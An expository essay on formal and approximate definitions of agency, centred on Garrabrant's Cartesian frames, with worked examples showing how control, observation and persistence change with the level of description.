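# Approximate notions of agency in coarse-grained models of the world

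## Why would anyone want an approximate definition of an agent?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that chooses between options and can adapt its choices to what it learns. Examples include people, companies, chess programs and even thermostats. Formal theories of agency give exact conditions for an agent to bring about a fact, learn one, or remain the same agent over time. These conditions allow no exceptions, but the models in which people actually speak of agents leave out most of the world's detail. When the conditions are applied to such models, a single freak accident or a difference too small for anyone to care about can make them fail. An approximate notion of agency loosens an exact definition to allow for such cases. A system may satisfy it to some degree, with a small rate of failure, or under one description of the world but not another.

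### The input-output picture

Most formal work starts with an agent and a separate environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns observations, often with a reward, a number that scores how things are going. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has this form. At each step, the agent's action is a function of all the actions, observations and rewards so far, and the next observation and reward are a function of that history plus the new action. Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

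*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game.

Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. Her body and brain are made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. She also has no controller for acting on the environment from outside, because her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment. They call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like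 Emmy, including every agent anyone has met, "embedded".

The change causes the most trouble for the channels. Suppose that two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so whatever the first decides, the second decides too. Should the first robot count the second one's movements among its own outputs? Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself", and the physics of the two robots does not make any one boundary correct.

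The approximation that matters here is mainly in the concept of an agent, and only secondarily in how well an agent performs. AIXI is uncomputable, so real agents, being finite, can only approximate it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI still explains one part of realistic agency, which is roughly updating beliefs over a good enough set of hypotheses. But embedded agents also face problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. For example, a faster computer would not help Emmy, their embedded agent, work out where she ends and the world begins.

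Engineers design the inputs and outputs of a thermostat, and for most purposes the dualistic model, which treats an agent as a box with an input and an output, describes it well. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, grants that this model is often useful and wants to keep it as a high-level approximation with known limitations. To know those limitations, we have to be able to say when the model holds and how inaccurate it is, and we can't do either within a theory that begins by assuming an input and an output.

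### Possible worlds at two levels of detail

To call one description a high-level approximation of another, we need a way to compare descriptions of the same situation. For example, suppose a commuter owns a black umbrella and a red one, and each day is either rainy or sunny. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at the level of detail the model uses. If the model records the weather and what the commuter carries, there are six possible worlds: rain or sun, each combined with the black umbrella, the red umbrella or none. We call the set of all six W. These worlds leave out anything the model doesn't record, such as what the commuter had for breakfast.

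A coarser model records only the weather and whether the commuter carries an umbrella. Its set V has four possible worlds. A map p from W to V takes each detailed world to its coarse counterpart, so rain-with-black and rain-with-red both go to rain-with-umbrella. The map is surjective, meaning that every world in V is the counterpart of at least one world in W. Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) requires only this for V to count as a coarse version of W.

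The map p also partitions W, which means it divides W into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. There are four cells: the two worlds with rain and an umbrella, the two with sun and an umbrella, and two cells with a single world each. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) suggest imagining W as a plane, drawing boundaries around neighbourhoods, and treating each neighbourhood as a possible world. A statement is true at one of these coarser worlds if it is true throughout the neighbourhood, and unsettled if it is true in one part and false in another. In V, it is settled whether the commuter has an umbrella but not whether the umbrella is red.

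One partition refines another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. For example, a third model that records only whether the commuter gets wet has two cells, rain without an umbrella and everything else, and the four-cell partition refines it. But if a model records only the colour of what the commuter carries, its cells cut across those of V and neither partition refines the other, so descriptions can't all be ranked by level of detail. There is also more than one way to go back from coarse to fine. Someone who knows only the coarse world rain-with-umbrella must guess the colour, and the same is true for sun-with-umbrella. This gives four different maps from V into W, and applying p after any of them returns every coarse world to itself.

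Both W and V are already very coarse. An atom-by-atom description of the same morning has no line separating the hand from the handle, and the commuter gains and loses atoms with every breath. The words "commuter", "umbrella" and "carry" belong to high-level models. Demski and Garrabrant say the same of tables and chairs, and add that models at different levels do not line up perfectly and may contradict one another. This can be harmless, since everybody understands that high-level models are approximations, or it can be a sign that one of the models needs revision. A surjective map p is therefore the simple case, in which every detailed world has exactly one coarse counterpart and the two levels do not contradict each other.

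Even in the tidy case, the choice of level can affect which act looks best. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished the small world in which a person frames a decision from the large world that contains everything the person left out. Garrabrant and colleagues recall his question of what guarantees that the best act in the small world would also be the best in a larger one. For example, taking an umbrella on a rainy day looks plainly right in V, but in a finer model the only umbrella at hand may belong to somebody else.

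### Acting, learning and persisting

Much of what people want to say about agents depends on three notions. An agent acts on a fact when its choice determines whether the fact holds. An agent learns a fact when it can make its choice depend on whether the fact holds. An agent persists when whatever chooses later is the same agent that chose earlier, and has since made some decisions and learned more facts.

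The input-output picture has action, learning and persistence built in: the agent acts by sending something down one channel, learns by receiving something on the other, and persists because its box stays where it is. For an embedded agent, none of this is built in. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, even its own future self has no privileged standing and is just another part of the environment.

In October 2020, Garrabrant proposed deriving three notions instead of assuming them: what an agent can do, what it can learn and what it means for it to persist. He starts from a Cartesian frame, roughly a table with the agent's options as rows, the possible environments as columns and a possible world in each entry. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes as basic the agent's freedom to choose among its options, the ways those options can correspond to histories of the world, and a criterion for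 when two histories count as the same in some coarse model. From these he hoped to derive "partial and approximate versions" of the three notions.

Garrabrant argues that deriving a notion makes it easier to approximate, partly because the theory then depends less on where one draws the boundary. He asks whether a speaker's output is the way the mouth moves or the words that come out. On the input-output picture, somebody has to decide. If we instead consider all the facts that the agent can force to be true or false, they include the movement, the words, and whatever follows from them. Similarly, we don't have to choose whether the commuter's output is the motion of an arm or the presence of an umbrella.

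Another reason is implicit in the proposal. An input channel is either in the diagram or not, with no degrees in between. But a derived notion rests on a condition, typically one that must hold for every environment or every pair of options, and such a condition can nearly hold. One can then count the exceptions and ask how likely or how large they are.

Garrabrant cites precedents for this strategy. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, one infers a diagram of what causes what from the structure of a joint probability distribution over many variables. In game theory, one can ask how much of a game's order of moves can be recovered from a table of strategies and outcomes alone. Garrabrant wanted to do the same for agency, and to find out which features of an agent depend on how one divides up the world when describing it. His theory covers only what agents could do, not what they do or ought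 to do.

The twelve-post sequence ended on 11 November 2020 with a list of directions for future work, including a fuller account of time, more general kinds of observation, and uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one already knows. It contained exact definitions and theorems about them, including theorems about coarse models, but no finished theory of approximate agency. When Garrabrant and colleagues presented part of the framework to philosophers a year later, they still listed a probability measure over environments as something to add. Without probabilities, the framework cannot express that an option nearly always works.

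By then Garrabrant had moved on to a successor framework, finite factored sets, again in large part to handle different levels of description. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he said his main issue with Pearl's framework was its "failure to work well with abstraction". In his post *Saving Time* (2021), he traces the difficulty to diagrams where one variable is a coarser version of another, a case he thinks Pearl's theory is not ready to handle.

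### Tolerating errors and changing the description

We can weaken an exact definition of an agent in two ways, which fix different problems. One is to keep the description of the world and allow some violations of the definition. The other is to change the description and require the definition to hold exactly there.

If the catch on the commuter's umbrella sticks on one morning in a hundred, taking the umbrella no longer guarantees that the commuter stays dry in the rain. On a strict reading, the commuter then has no control over staying dry. The natural remedy is a tolerance that counts an option if it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.01 in this case. A coarser model would not help if it still separated wet mornings from dry ones, because the map p would send the morning with the stuck catch to a wet world. Excluding that morning from the model is an assumption that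 amounts to a tolerance.

Now suppose that the catch works, and that the commuter looks out of the window each morning and takes the umbrella only if it is raining. This looks like a clear case of learning about the weather. A strict test might require that the commuter's rainy morning be the same possible world as the rainy morning of somebody who takes an umbrella regardless. In a detailed model the two mornings always differ, because the commuter has spent ten seconds at the window and remembers a wet street. This difference is not a malfunction, and it occurs on every rainy day, so the commuter would fail the test even if it tolerated any failure rate below 100 per cent. If the description leaves out the ten seconds and the memory, the two mornings become one possible world. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes more generally that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description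 as well as on the agent and the thing observed.

We could also handle the window by introducing a distance between possible worlds and treating two worlds as the same if they lie within some small ε of each other. Coarsening is a special case in which two worlds have distance 0 if p sends them to the same place and distance 1 otherwise, so exactness in V becomes zero tolerance in W. Not every tolerance is a coarsening, though, because closeness is not transitive. Worlds in the same cell of a partition are equivalent, and a chain of a hundred such equivalences stays in that cell. But if each of a hundred umbrellas tilts one degree further than the last, every neighbouring pair is close while the first and last point in different directions. Small errors can therefore add up along a chain of steps, whereas repeatedly using an exact coarse description produces no such drift.

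The drawback is Savage's problem again, because exactness in V implies nothing about whatever V leaves out. Tolerances keep the detail but require a probability or a distance, and Cartesian frames as Garrabrant defined them contain neither. One can also combine the two methods by building a simple model with an agent in it and requiring only that it match a detailed model up to some error. For models of cause and effect, the exact version of this match is causal abstraction, which requires that intervening and then simplifying give the same result as simplifying and then intervening.

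## What do acting, learning and persisting mean when defined exactly?

### The matrix

Garrabrant defines all three notions in terms of a single object, the Cartesian frame. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environments, and · is a rule that takes an option a and an environment e and returns a possible world a · e. If A and E are finite, we can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a possible world in each entry.

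Take the commuter from the previous section and ignore the colour of the umbrella. This leaves four possible worlds, which we can write as ur, us, nr and ns. The first letter stands for umbrella or none, and the second for rain or sun. If the commuter has to decide without seeing the weather, the frame looks like this:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

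Game theorists draw similar tables, but with payoffs in the entries instead of possible worlds. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes each row as a way the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling the rows "actions". If the possible worlds are histories of a whole year, a row is a plan for the year, including how the agent would respond to anything that might happen.

The name "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes, who separated the soul from the physical world. A frame also separates an agent from its surroundings, but it is only one of many ways to divide the same W. Swapping the rows and columns of the commuter's table gives another frame over the same four worlds, in which the weather has the options and the commuter is the environment. Nothing in the definition makes either frame the right one.

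Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act, because they lead to the same outcome in every environment. For example, the commuter could whistle while carrying the umbrella, but W doesn't record whistling, so a row for this would repeat the first. They treat identical columns the same way, and they call two frames "biextensionally equivalent" if they match once we delete the duplicates.

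### Acting

A property of the world is a set S of possible worlds. For example, "the commuter has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. Four possible worlds give 2⁴ = 16 properties, including the empty set, which is never true, and W, which is always true.

A property S is ensurable if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every environment e. This means some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S. S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside it, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. In the commuter's frame, seven of the sixteen properties are ensurable and seven are preventable, but only two, having an umbrella and not having one, are controllable.

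The order of the conditions matters because a single option has to work in every environment. For example, the property "the commuter has an umbrella exactly when it rains", which is {ur, ns}, is not ensurable. Each kind of weather has an option that makes the property true, but the two options differ, and a commuter who can't see the weather doesn't know which to pick.

Staying dry, {ur, us, ns}, is ensurable because carrying an umbrella guarantees it. It is not controllable, because no option gets the commuter wet on a sunny day. If we delete the sunny column, which Garrabrant calls "assuming" rain, staying dry becomes controllable. Deleting columns or adding rows never reduces what an agent controls.

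To control whether something happens, an agent must be able to guarantee that it happens and also be able to guarantee that it doesn't. These guarantees may come from different options, which is easy to overlook. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) originally claimed that an agent free to choose between two sets of options can control only what it could already control with one of the sets alone. Garrabrant deleted the claim after Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments. The claim fails if, for example, one switch can guarantee that a lamp is on but not that it is off, and a second switch can guarantee that it is off but not that it is on. Neither switch alone gives control of the lamp, but someone who can choose between the switches does control it.

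### Learning

Garrabrant's definition of observing does not mention eyes, signals or beliefs. An agent observes a property if it can make its choice depend on that property in any way it likes. Suppose that the commuter now sees the weather before deciding. There are two new options, and the frame has four rows:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
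| umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

To state the definition, take any two options a₀ and a₁ and a property S. The conditional policy "if S, then a₀; if not, a₁" is an option a that meets two requirements in every environment e:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

S is observable if the agent has such an option for every choice of a₀ and a₁. Whether S holds is judged in the world a · e that results from the conditional policy itself, and the theorem below depends mostly on this detail.

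Rain, the property {ur, nr}, is observable in the four-row frame. A conditional policy on rain takes its rainy entry from one row and its sunny entry from another. There are two possible entries for rain and two for sun, which gives four possible policies, and the table contains all of them. In the earlier two-row frame, the policy "if it rains, take the umbrella; if not, leave it" would need a row with the entries ur and ns. Rain is not observable there because no such row exists. Seeing the weather also increases the number of properties the commuter controls from two to four, because the commuter can now guarantee that the umbrella matches the rain, or that it doesn't.

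We can treat the first two rows as the commuter's basic options and the last two as policies built from them. Garrabrant points out that we could equally start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather". Always carrying an umbrella is then the conditional policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun. The matrix fits both readings equally well, so the definition of observing can't depend on which options are basic.

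The definition is strict because it requires every conditional policy to be available. Suppose the commuter cannot choose the policy "if it rains, leave the umbrella; if not, take it". The other three rows remain, so the commuter can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. But rain is no longer observable under the definition, even though we would ordinarily say that this commuter can see the rain.

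Adding a row can also make a property unobservable. A commuter whose only option is to carry the umbrella trivially observes everything, because any conditional policy can use only that option, and so the option itself implements the policy. Adding the option of leaving the umbrella at home gives the first table again, where rain is not observable. So an agent can lose observations by gaining options, although it can never lose control that way.

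If S and T are both observable, so are "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". To see this for "S or T", take an option a₂ that implements "if S, then a₀; if not, a₁", and then an option a₃ that implements "if T, then a₀; if not, a₂". Then a₃ copies a₀ whenever S or T holds and copies a₁ otherwise. An agent therefore observes whatever follows logically from its observations, whereas most models of agents separate raw sensory data from what the agent could infer. When W is finite, a partition of W summarises what an agent observes. The agent can tell which cell the world is in but can't distinguish between worlds in the same cell.

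Garrabrant also proves that S is observable exactly when we can divide the agent into two, one that decides what to do in S-worlds and has a promise that S holds, and one that decides what to do otherwise and has a promise that S doesn't hold. The commuter who sees the weather is equivalent to a rainy-day commuter and a sunny-day commuter with two options each. An option for the pair consists of one choice by each commuter, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows.

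### A meteor before birth

Garrabrant's third version of the umbrella example adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. In that environment the agent can't carry an umbrella, so every option leads to the same new world, m.

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella only in rain | ur | ns | m |
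| umbrella only in sun | nr | us | m |

Every row contains m, so every ensurable property must include m and every preventable property must exclude it. No property can both include and exclude m, so the agent controls nothing, not even whether it has an umbrella. The most it can guarantee is a conditional fact such as "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella", which is the property {ur, us, m}.

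The agent can observe almost the same things as before. Rain and sun are still observable, and so is the meteor, which is odd because the meteor would have prevented the agent from ever existing. The meteor meets the definition because every option gives the same result in its column, so the conditional policies that the definition requires exist automatically.

Garrabrant suggests two ways around the loss of control. We could treat ensurable properties, rather than controllable ones, as the agent's outputs, which would leave the agent with many outputs. Or we could assume that there is no meteor and delete the third column, which restores the previous frame. Both work, but the second requires deciding which environments to leave out. The obvious reason to leave out the meteor is that it is very unlikely, but using that criterion requires probabilities, which a Cartesian frame doesn't have.

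### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In all three umbrella frames, no property is both observable and controllable. This is a theorem for every Cartesian frame with at least one possible environment.

Suppose S is controllable, so the agent has an option a₁ that ensures S and an option a₀ that prevents it. If S were also observable, the agent would have an option a that implements the policy "if S, do a₀; if not, do a₁". Take any environment e and ask whether a · e is in S.

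- If it is, then a copies a₀, so a · e = a₀ · e, which is not in S.
- If it isn't, then a copies a₁, so a · e = a₁ · e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory, so no option could implement the policy, even one we added to A. The policy resembles the sentence "this sentence is false". For the commuter, it would be "carry an umbrella if and only if I am not carrying one".

The argument needs only one environment in which S depends on the agent's choice, so it proves a stronger result. If S is observable, then each column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. An agent can therefore observe only what the environment determines regardless of the agent's choice. Checking the columns is a quick test, but S can pass it without being observable. In the commuter's first frame, each column is either all rain or all sun, yet rain is not observable because the agent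 lacks the options to respond to it.

The test also implies that a property S is inevitable if it is both observable and ensurable. If an option ensures S, then every column has at least one entry in S, so by the test every entry of every column is in S.

Two extreme frames over the four umbrella worlds show the trade-off between control and observation. In the first, a bystander has one option and faces four environments, one for each world. In the second, an all-powerful agent faces one environment and has four options, each of which brings about a different world, weather included. The bystander observes all sixteen properties but controls none of them. The all-powerful agent controls fourteen, all except the impossible property and the inevitable one, and observes only those two.

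This looks backwards if observing means going to look at something, since an agent that can do anything should be able to look. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defends the result in terms of what an agent can condition its choices on. The all-powerful agent has nothing to condition on, because its choice settles every fact. The bystander can condition its one option on anything, but only in the trivial sense that it would do the same thing regardless. I would put more weight on the argument about the all-powerful agent than on the one about the bystander.

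A more ordinary objection is that people do observe things they control. The commuter decides whether to take an umbrella and, ten minutes later, can look down and see whether there is one. In the frames so far, a single option includes both the choice of umbrella and everything that follows from it, so the frames don't distinguish earlier from later. To answer the objection, we need to represent time.

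### Persisting

Garrabrant's example of an agent acting over time is a game in which Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees Zoe's digit and chooses the third. There are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111.

From Yosef's point of view, Zoe is the environment. She has four strategies: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy his first digit, or flip it. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and the same four strategies for the third, except that he copies or flips Zoe's digit. He therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 options, and there are 4 environments.

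| Yosef's option | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then flip | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then flip | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

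Yosef sees Zoe's digit before he makes his last choice, but the second digit is not observable in this frame. It fails the column test because the column where Zoe copies Yosef is mixed, with a second digit of 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four. The definition requires that Yosef be able to base his whole option on the second digit, but he can base only his third digit on it. For example, he would have to be able to follow the policy "if the second digit is 0, start with 1; if it is 1, start with 0", which is impossible when Zoe copies him.

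The remedy is to externalise Yosef's first digit, which means moving that part of his choice into the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the operation with a team of two players. The first player's choice narrows the team's behaviour to a group of options, and the second must have an option ready for each group. Here the first player is Yosef at the start of the game, and the second is Yosef afterwards.

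We partition the possible worlds by their first digit. Two of Yosef's options go into the same group if they lead to the same first digit in every environment, so the top four rows form one group and the bottom four form the other. Each new environment pairs a group with one of Zoe's strategies, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 of them. Each new option consists of one row from each group, because Yosef must now be ready for either first digit, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 of them. Many of the new columns are duplicates. For instance, a first digit of 0 leads to the same results whether Zoe always chooses 0 or copies. Removing the duplicates leaves four columns, one for each possible pair of first two digits: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

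Each of the 16 options is now a rule that gives a third digit for each of those four cases. These are all 2⁴ possible rules, so Yosef can base his choice on the second digit in any way he likes, which makes the second digit observable. The first digit is observable too, which answers the objection about the umbrella. The commuter cannot observe whether they have an umbrella when deciding whether to take one, but can observe it in every later decision.

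Taking a decision away from Yosef doubles the number of his options, because each option must now include a plan for a first digit of 0 and a plan for a first digit of 1. In the original frame, if he started with 0, he needed no plan for starting with 1, and two options that differed only in such a plan would have been the same row. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of an agent's power. The number of properties the agent controls is more informative, and we can count them for each stage of the game, out of the 2⁸ = 256 properties of the eight worlds.

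| Externalised so far | Options | Environments | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| all three digits | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

By the end, Yosef is in the position of the bystander, with nothing left to decide and nothing that he cannot observe.

The general definition treats a time as a partition T of the set W of possible worlds. If the worlds are complete histories, two of them are in the same cell of T when they agree on everything up to that time. Histories that agree up to one time can differ by a later one, so each partition refines the one before it. The sequence starts with all of W in one cell and ends with each world in its own cell. A property is observable after time T if it is observable in the frame that we get by externalising T.

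Externalising each partition in turn produces a sequence of frames, and each frame's agent is a subagent of the one before, in the way a player is a subagent of a team. Each subagent is the agent from a certain time onward, holding every decision it has not yet made, rather than a time slice such as Yosef at the third move. The Yosef of the opening frame is a team made up of whoever picks the first digit and the Yosef who makes the remaining decisions. To get a time slice, we can take the first member of that team on its own. Garrabrant considers the onward version the more natural notion, and it fits the idea of persistence better because a slice disappears after making one decision.

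Control can only shrink along such a sequence, and observation can only grow. If the later Yosef has a rule that guarantees some property whatever the first digit was, the earlier Yosef could have guaranteed it too, by picking any first digit and then following the rule. Similarly, observation can't shrink because if every decision in the agent's plan can depend on some fact, so can the decisions it has left.

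Externalising a decision differs from committing to one. If Yosef commits to starting with 0, we delete the bottom four rows of his table, and no possible world that begins with 1 remains. If we externalise his first digit instead, all eight worlds remain possible, and his later self has a plan for each case. Time in this account separates possible worlds without eliminating any. The second digit becomes observable as soon as we externalise the first, before Zoe has moved, because all of Yosef's remaining choices come after her move and can therefore depend on it. Externalising her digit too would leave his frame unchanged, because he makes no decisions between his first digit and hers.

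This is a narrow account of persistence. It does not allow for forgetting, because what an agent can observe never shrinks. If a person can use a fact in an early decision but has forgotten it by a later one, the plan as a whole lacks some conditional policies, and the fact is unobservable from the start. Somebody also has to supply the partitions that represent time, and the results about control and observation hold for any sequence of successively finer partitions, even one that does not follow time. The account does not refer to bodies, memories or boundaries in space, and it connects the later Yosef to the earlier one only by the fact that his options are what remains of the earlier one's options.

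### What the definitions assume

The largest assumption is that the agent has options. Demski and Garrabrant asked what it could mean for Emmy, their embedded agent, to choose the best action when she only ever takes one. Cartesian frames do not answer this question. A frame lists several rows, and the theory assumes that the agent could choose any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this assumption with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition the agent can make true if he pleases. Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that frames can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws and that they describe what agency looks like from the inside.

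What an agent can observe and control therefore depends heavily on which options we include in A. For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. If we include only what its wiring makes it do, the matrix has one row, and the thermostat observes everything and controls nothing. If we include every way an engineer could have wired it, such as to heat only when the room is warm, the temperature outside becomes observable in a more interesting sense and the state of the heating becomes controllable. The definitions apply equally well to both matrices and give no reason to prefer one. Shah makes a similar point with a deliberately unnatural frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. We can work out what the atmosphere can ensure and prevent, but this is not evidence that it is an agent.

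Frames contain no goals, so the option of carrying an umbrella only in the sun, though silly, matters as much to the definition of observing as the option of carrying one only in the rain.

Without probabilities, every environment also counts equally. A meteor strike with a one-in-a-billion chance removes the commuter's control as completely as one with a nine-in-ten chance. Adding a single column can destroy control, while observation can fail because a single row is missing.

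The definition of observing also requires a conditional policy to lead to exactly the same possible world as the option it copies. The commuter who looks out of the window fails this test in a detailed model.

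## What changes when the same agent is described in less detail?

The commuter who looks out of the window fails the test for observing rain in a detailed model and passes it in a coarser one. To say what else changes, we need a way to convert a Cartesian frame over a detailed set of possible worlds W into one over a coarse set V.

### Coarsened frames

The construction in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* leaves the options and environments unchanged and replaces every possible world w in the matrix with its coarse counterpart p(w). If option a led to the world a · e in environment e, it now leads to p(a · e). Options stay separate even when their results become the same.

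Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with an agent requesting a snack. It can ask for chocolate or not, and what it gets depends on what is available.

| | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The agent enjoys each of the two fruits at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. If a coarse model records only enjoyment, the columns that differed only in the kind of fruit become identical, and deleting the duplicates leaves two columns.

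| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Rows can become duplicates in the same way. Frames that were equivalent in W stay equivalent in V, but frames that were not equivalent in W may become so.

### Control carries over in both directions, observation in one

We can compare the two levels only on properties that we can express at both, which excludes the colour of the umbrella if V leaves it out. Let T be a property of coarse worlds, and let S be the set of all detailed worlds that p maps into T.

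For any option a and environment e, the world a · e is in S exactly when p(a · e) is in T. A row therefore lies inside S exactly when its coarsened version lies inside T, and likewise for lying outside. So S is ensurable in the detailed frame if and only if T is ensurable in the coarse one, and the same holds for preventable and controllable. The coarse description may be unable to express some properties the agent controls, but coarsening doesn't change whether the agent can ensure, prevent or control the properties it can still express.

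Observation carries over from the detailed frame to the coarse one. If S is observable in W, then for any a₀ and a₁ the agent has an option a that implements the policy "if S, then a₀; if not, a₁". Since p maps identical worlds to the same coarse world, a still implements the policy in the coarse frame.

The reverse fails because observation depends on whether two worlds are identical, and p can map different worlds to the same coarse world. Control avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a world is in S, which p preserves. So if an agent cannot observe something in a coarse model, it cannot observe it in any finer model, but an agent that can observe something in a coarse model may be unable to in a finer one.

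### Is the number prime?

Garrabrant's example of the failure is an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Working out the answer takes a lot of energy and makes the AI hot. The AI can also answer without thinking, or waste energy for no reason. Each possible world specifies whether the number was prime, whether the answer was accurate, and whether the AI was hot or cold at the end.

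| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | accurate, hot | accurate, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | inaccurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| say "prime" without thinking | accurate, cold | inaccurate, cold |
| say "not prime" without thinking | inaccurate, cold | accurate, cold |
| waste energy, say "prime" | accurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | inaccurate, hot | accurate, hot |

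To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option for the policy "if it is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; if not, say 'not prime' without thinking". That option would be a row that is accurate and cold in both columns. No such row exists, because the AI has to compute to be right about both kinds of number, and computing makes it hot.

We can also count the conditional policies the AI lacks. When the environment alone determines a property, a conditional policy is any pairing of a way to fill the columns where the property holds with a way to fill the other columns. The property is observable exactly when every such pairing occurs as a row. Here each column contains four different entries, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairings, and the AI has six of them. In two of the missing ten, the AI would stay cold and be either always right or always wrong. In the other eight, it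 would run hot for one kind of number and stay cold for the other, which would require knowing the answer before deciding whether to work it out.

If the model leaves out heat, the two options that waste energy become duplicates of the two that answer without thinking, which leaves four distinct rows. Each column has two distinct entries, accurate and inaccurate. The four rows cover all 2 × 2 pairings of these entries, so whether the number is prime is now observable.

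| | Heat recorded | Heat left out |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct options | 6 | 4 |
| Controllable properties | 138 of 256 | 4 of 16 |
| Observable properties | 2 of 256 | 4 of 16 |

The four properties the AI controls in the coarse model, which leaves out heat, are being right, being wrong, saying "prime" and saying "not prime". It controls these in the detailed model too, along with 134 others that depend on heat. In the detailed model it observes only the impossible property and the inevitable one, while in the coarse model it also observes whether the number is prime.

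Garrabrant explains that something inside the agent usually does differ between following a conditional policy and following a fixed option. When we say that the agent observes the property, our description leaves out this difference. In everyday speech, too, a student who works out an answer has in some sense seen that it is right, although the work took ten minutes and a guess would have taken one second.

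### Observing by forgetting

A model can also leave out too much. Suppose the commuter has to decide whether to take the umbrella without seeing the weather, and the model records only the weather. The rows for taking and leaving the umbrella both become "rain, sun", so the commuter effectively has only one option. Rain then trivially counts as observable, even though the commuter cannot see it.

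The same thing happens in a description that looks more reasonable than one without umbrellas. Suppose the model records whether it rains and, if so, whether the commuter gets wet.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | dry in the rain | sunny |
| no umbrella | wet in the rain | sunny |

The policy "if it rains, take the umbrella; if not, leave it" has the entries "dry in the rain" and "sunny". The first row, where the commuter always takes the umbrella, has the same entries, so always taking it counts as carrying out the policy. Rain is therefore observable again, although the commuter knows nothing about the weather. The only reason to check the sky first is to avoid carrying an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model leaves out that nuisance. An observation is meaningful only if the agent can choose between at least two different results when the property holds and at least two when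 it doesn't.

The coarsest description that still mentions a property S has two possible worlds, S and not-S. In this description, S is observable exactly when the agent cannot affect whether S holds. A property is observable only if each column lies entirely inside it or entirely outside it. If every column does, each one contains a single coarse world repeated in every row, so all rows are identical and any option implements every conditional policy. If some column is mixed, S is not observable in this description or in any finer one.

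So if an agent has no influence over S, there is a description in which S is observable. For example, there is a description in which the agent observes whether it rained on Neptune yesterday. If an agent observes something at some level of description, we can therefore conclude only that the agent can't change it.

### Which details are safe to leave out?

Leaving out some details does not change what the agent can observe. If p never merges two worlds that occur in the same column, an option that copies another in the coarse frame also copies it in the detailed one, and a property that both levels can state is observable in both or in neither. The snack example meets this condition. The coarse model merges oranges with apples, but no column contains both, because the agent never chooses between them. Leaving out heat violates the condition, because "accurate, hot" and "accurate, cold" both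 occur in the column for prime numbers, where the AI can choose which to bring about.

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* also describes a way to go from coarse to fine that adds only safe details. It makes the choice of map from V back into W part of the environment, so each new environment consists of an old environment and one such map. In the prime-number example, there are four coarse worlds and each can be hot or cold, which gives 2⁴ = 16 maps. Combining these with the two old environments gives 2 × 16 = 32 new ones. Coarsening the resulting frame gives back the original coarse frame, except that each column appears 16 times.

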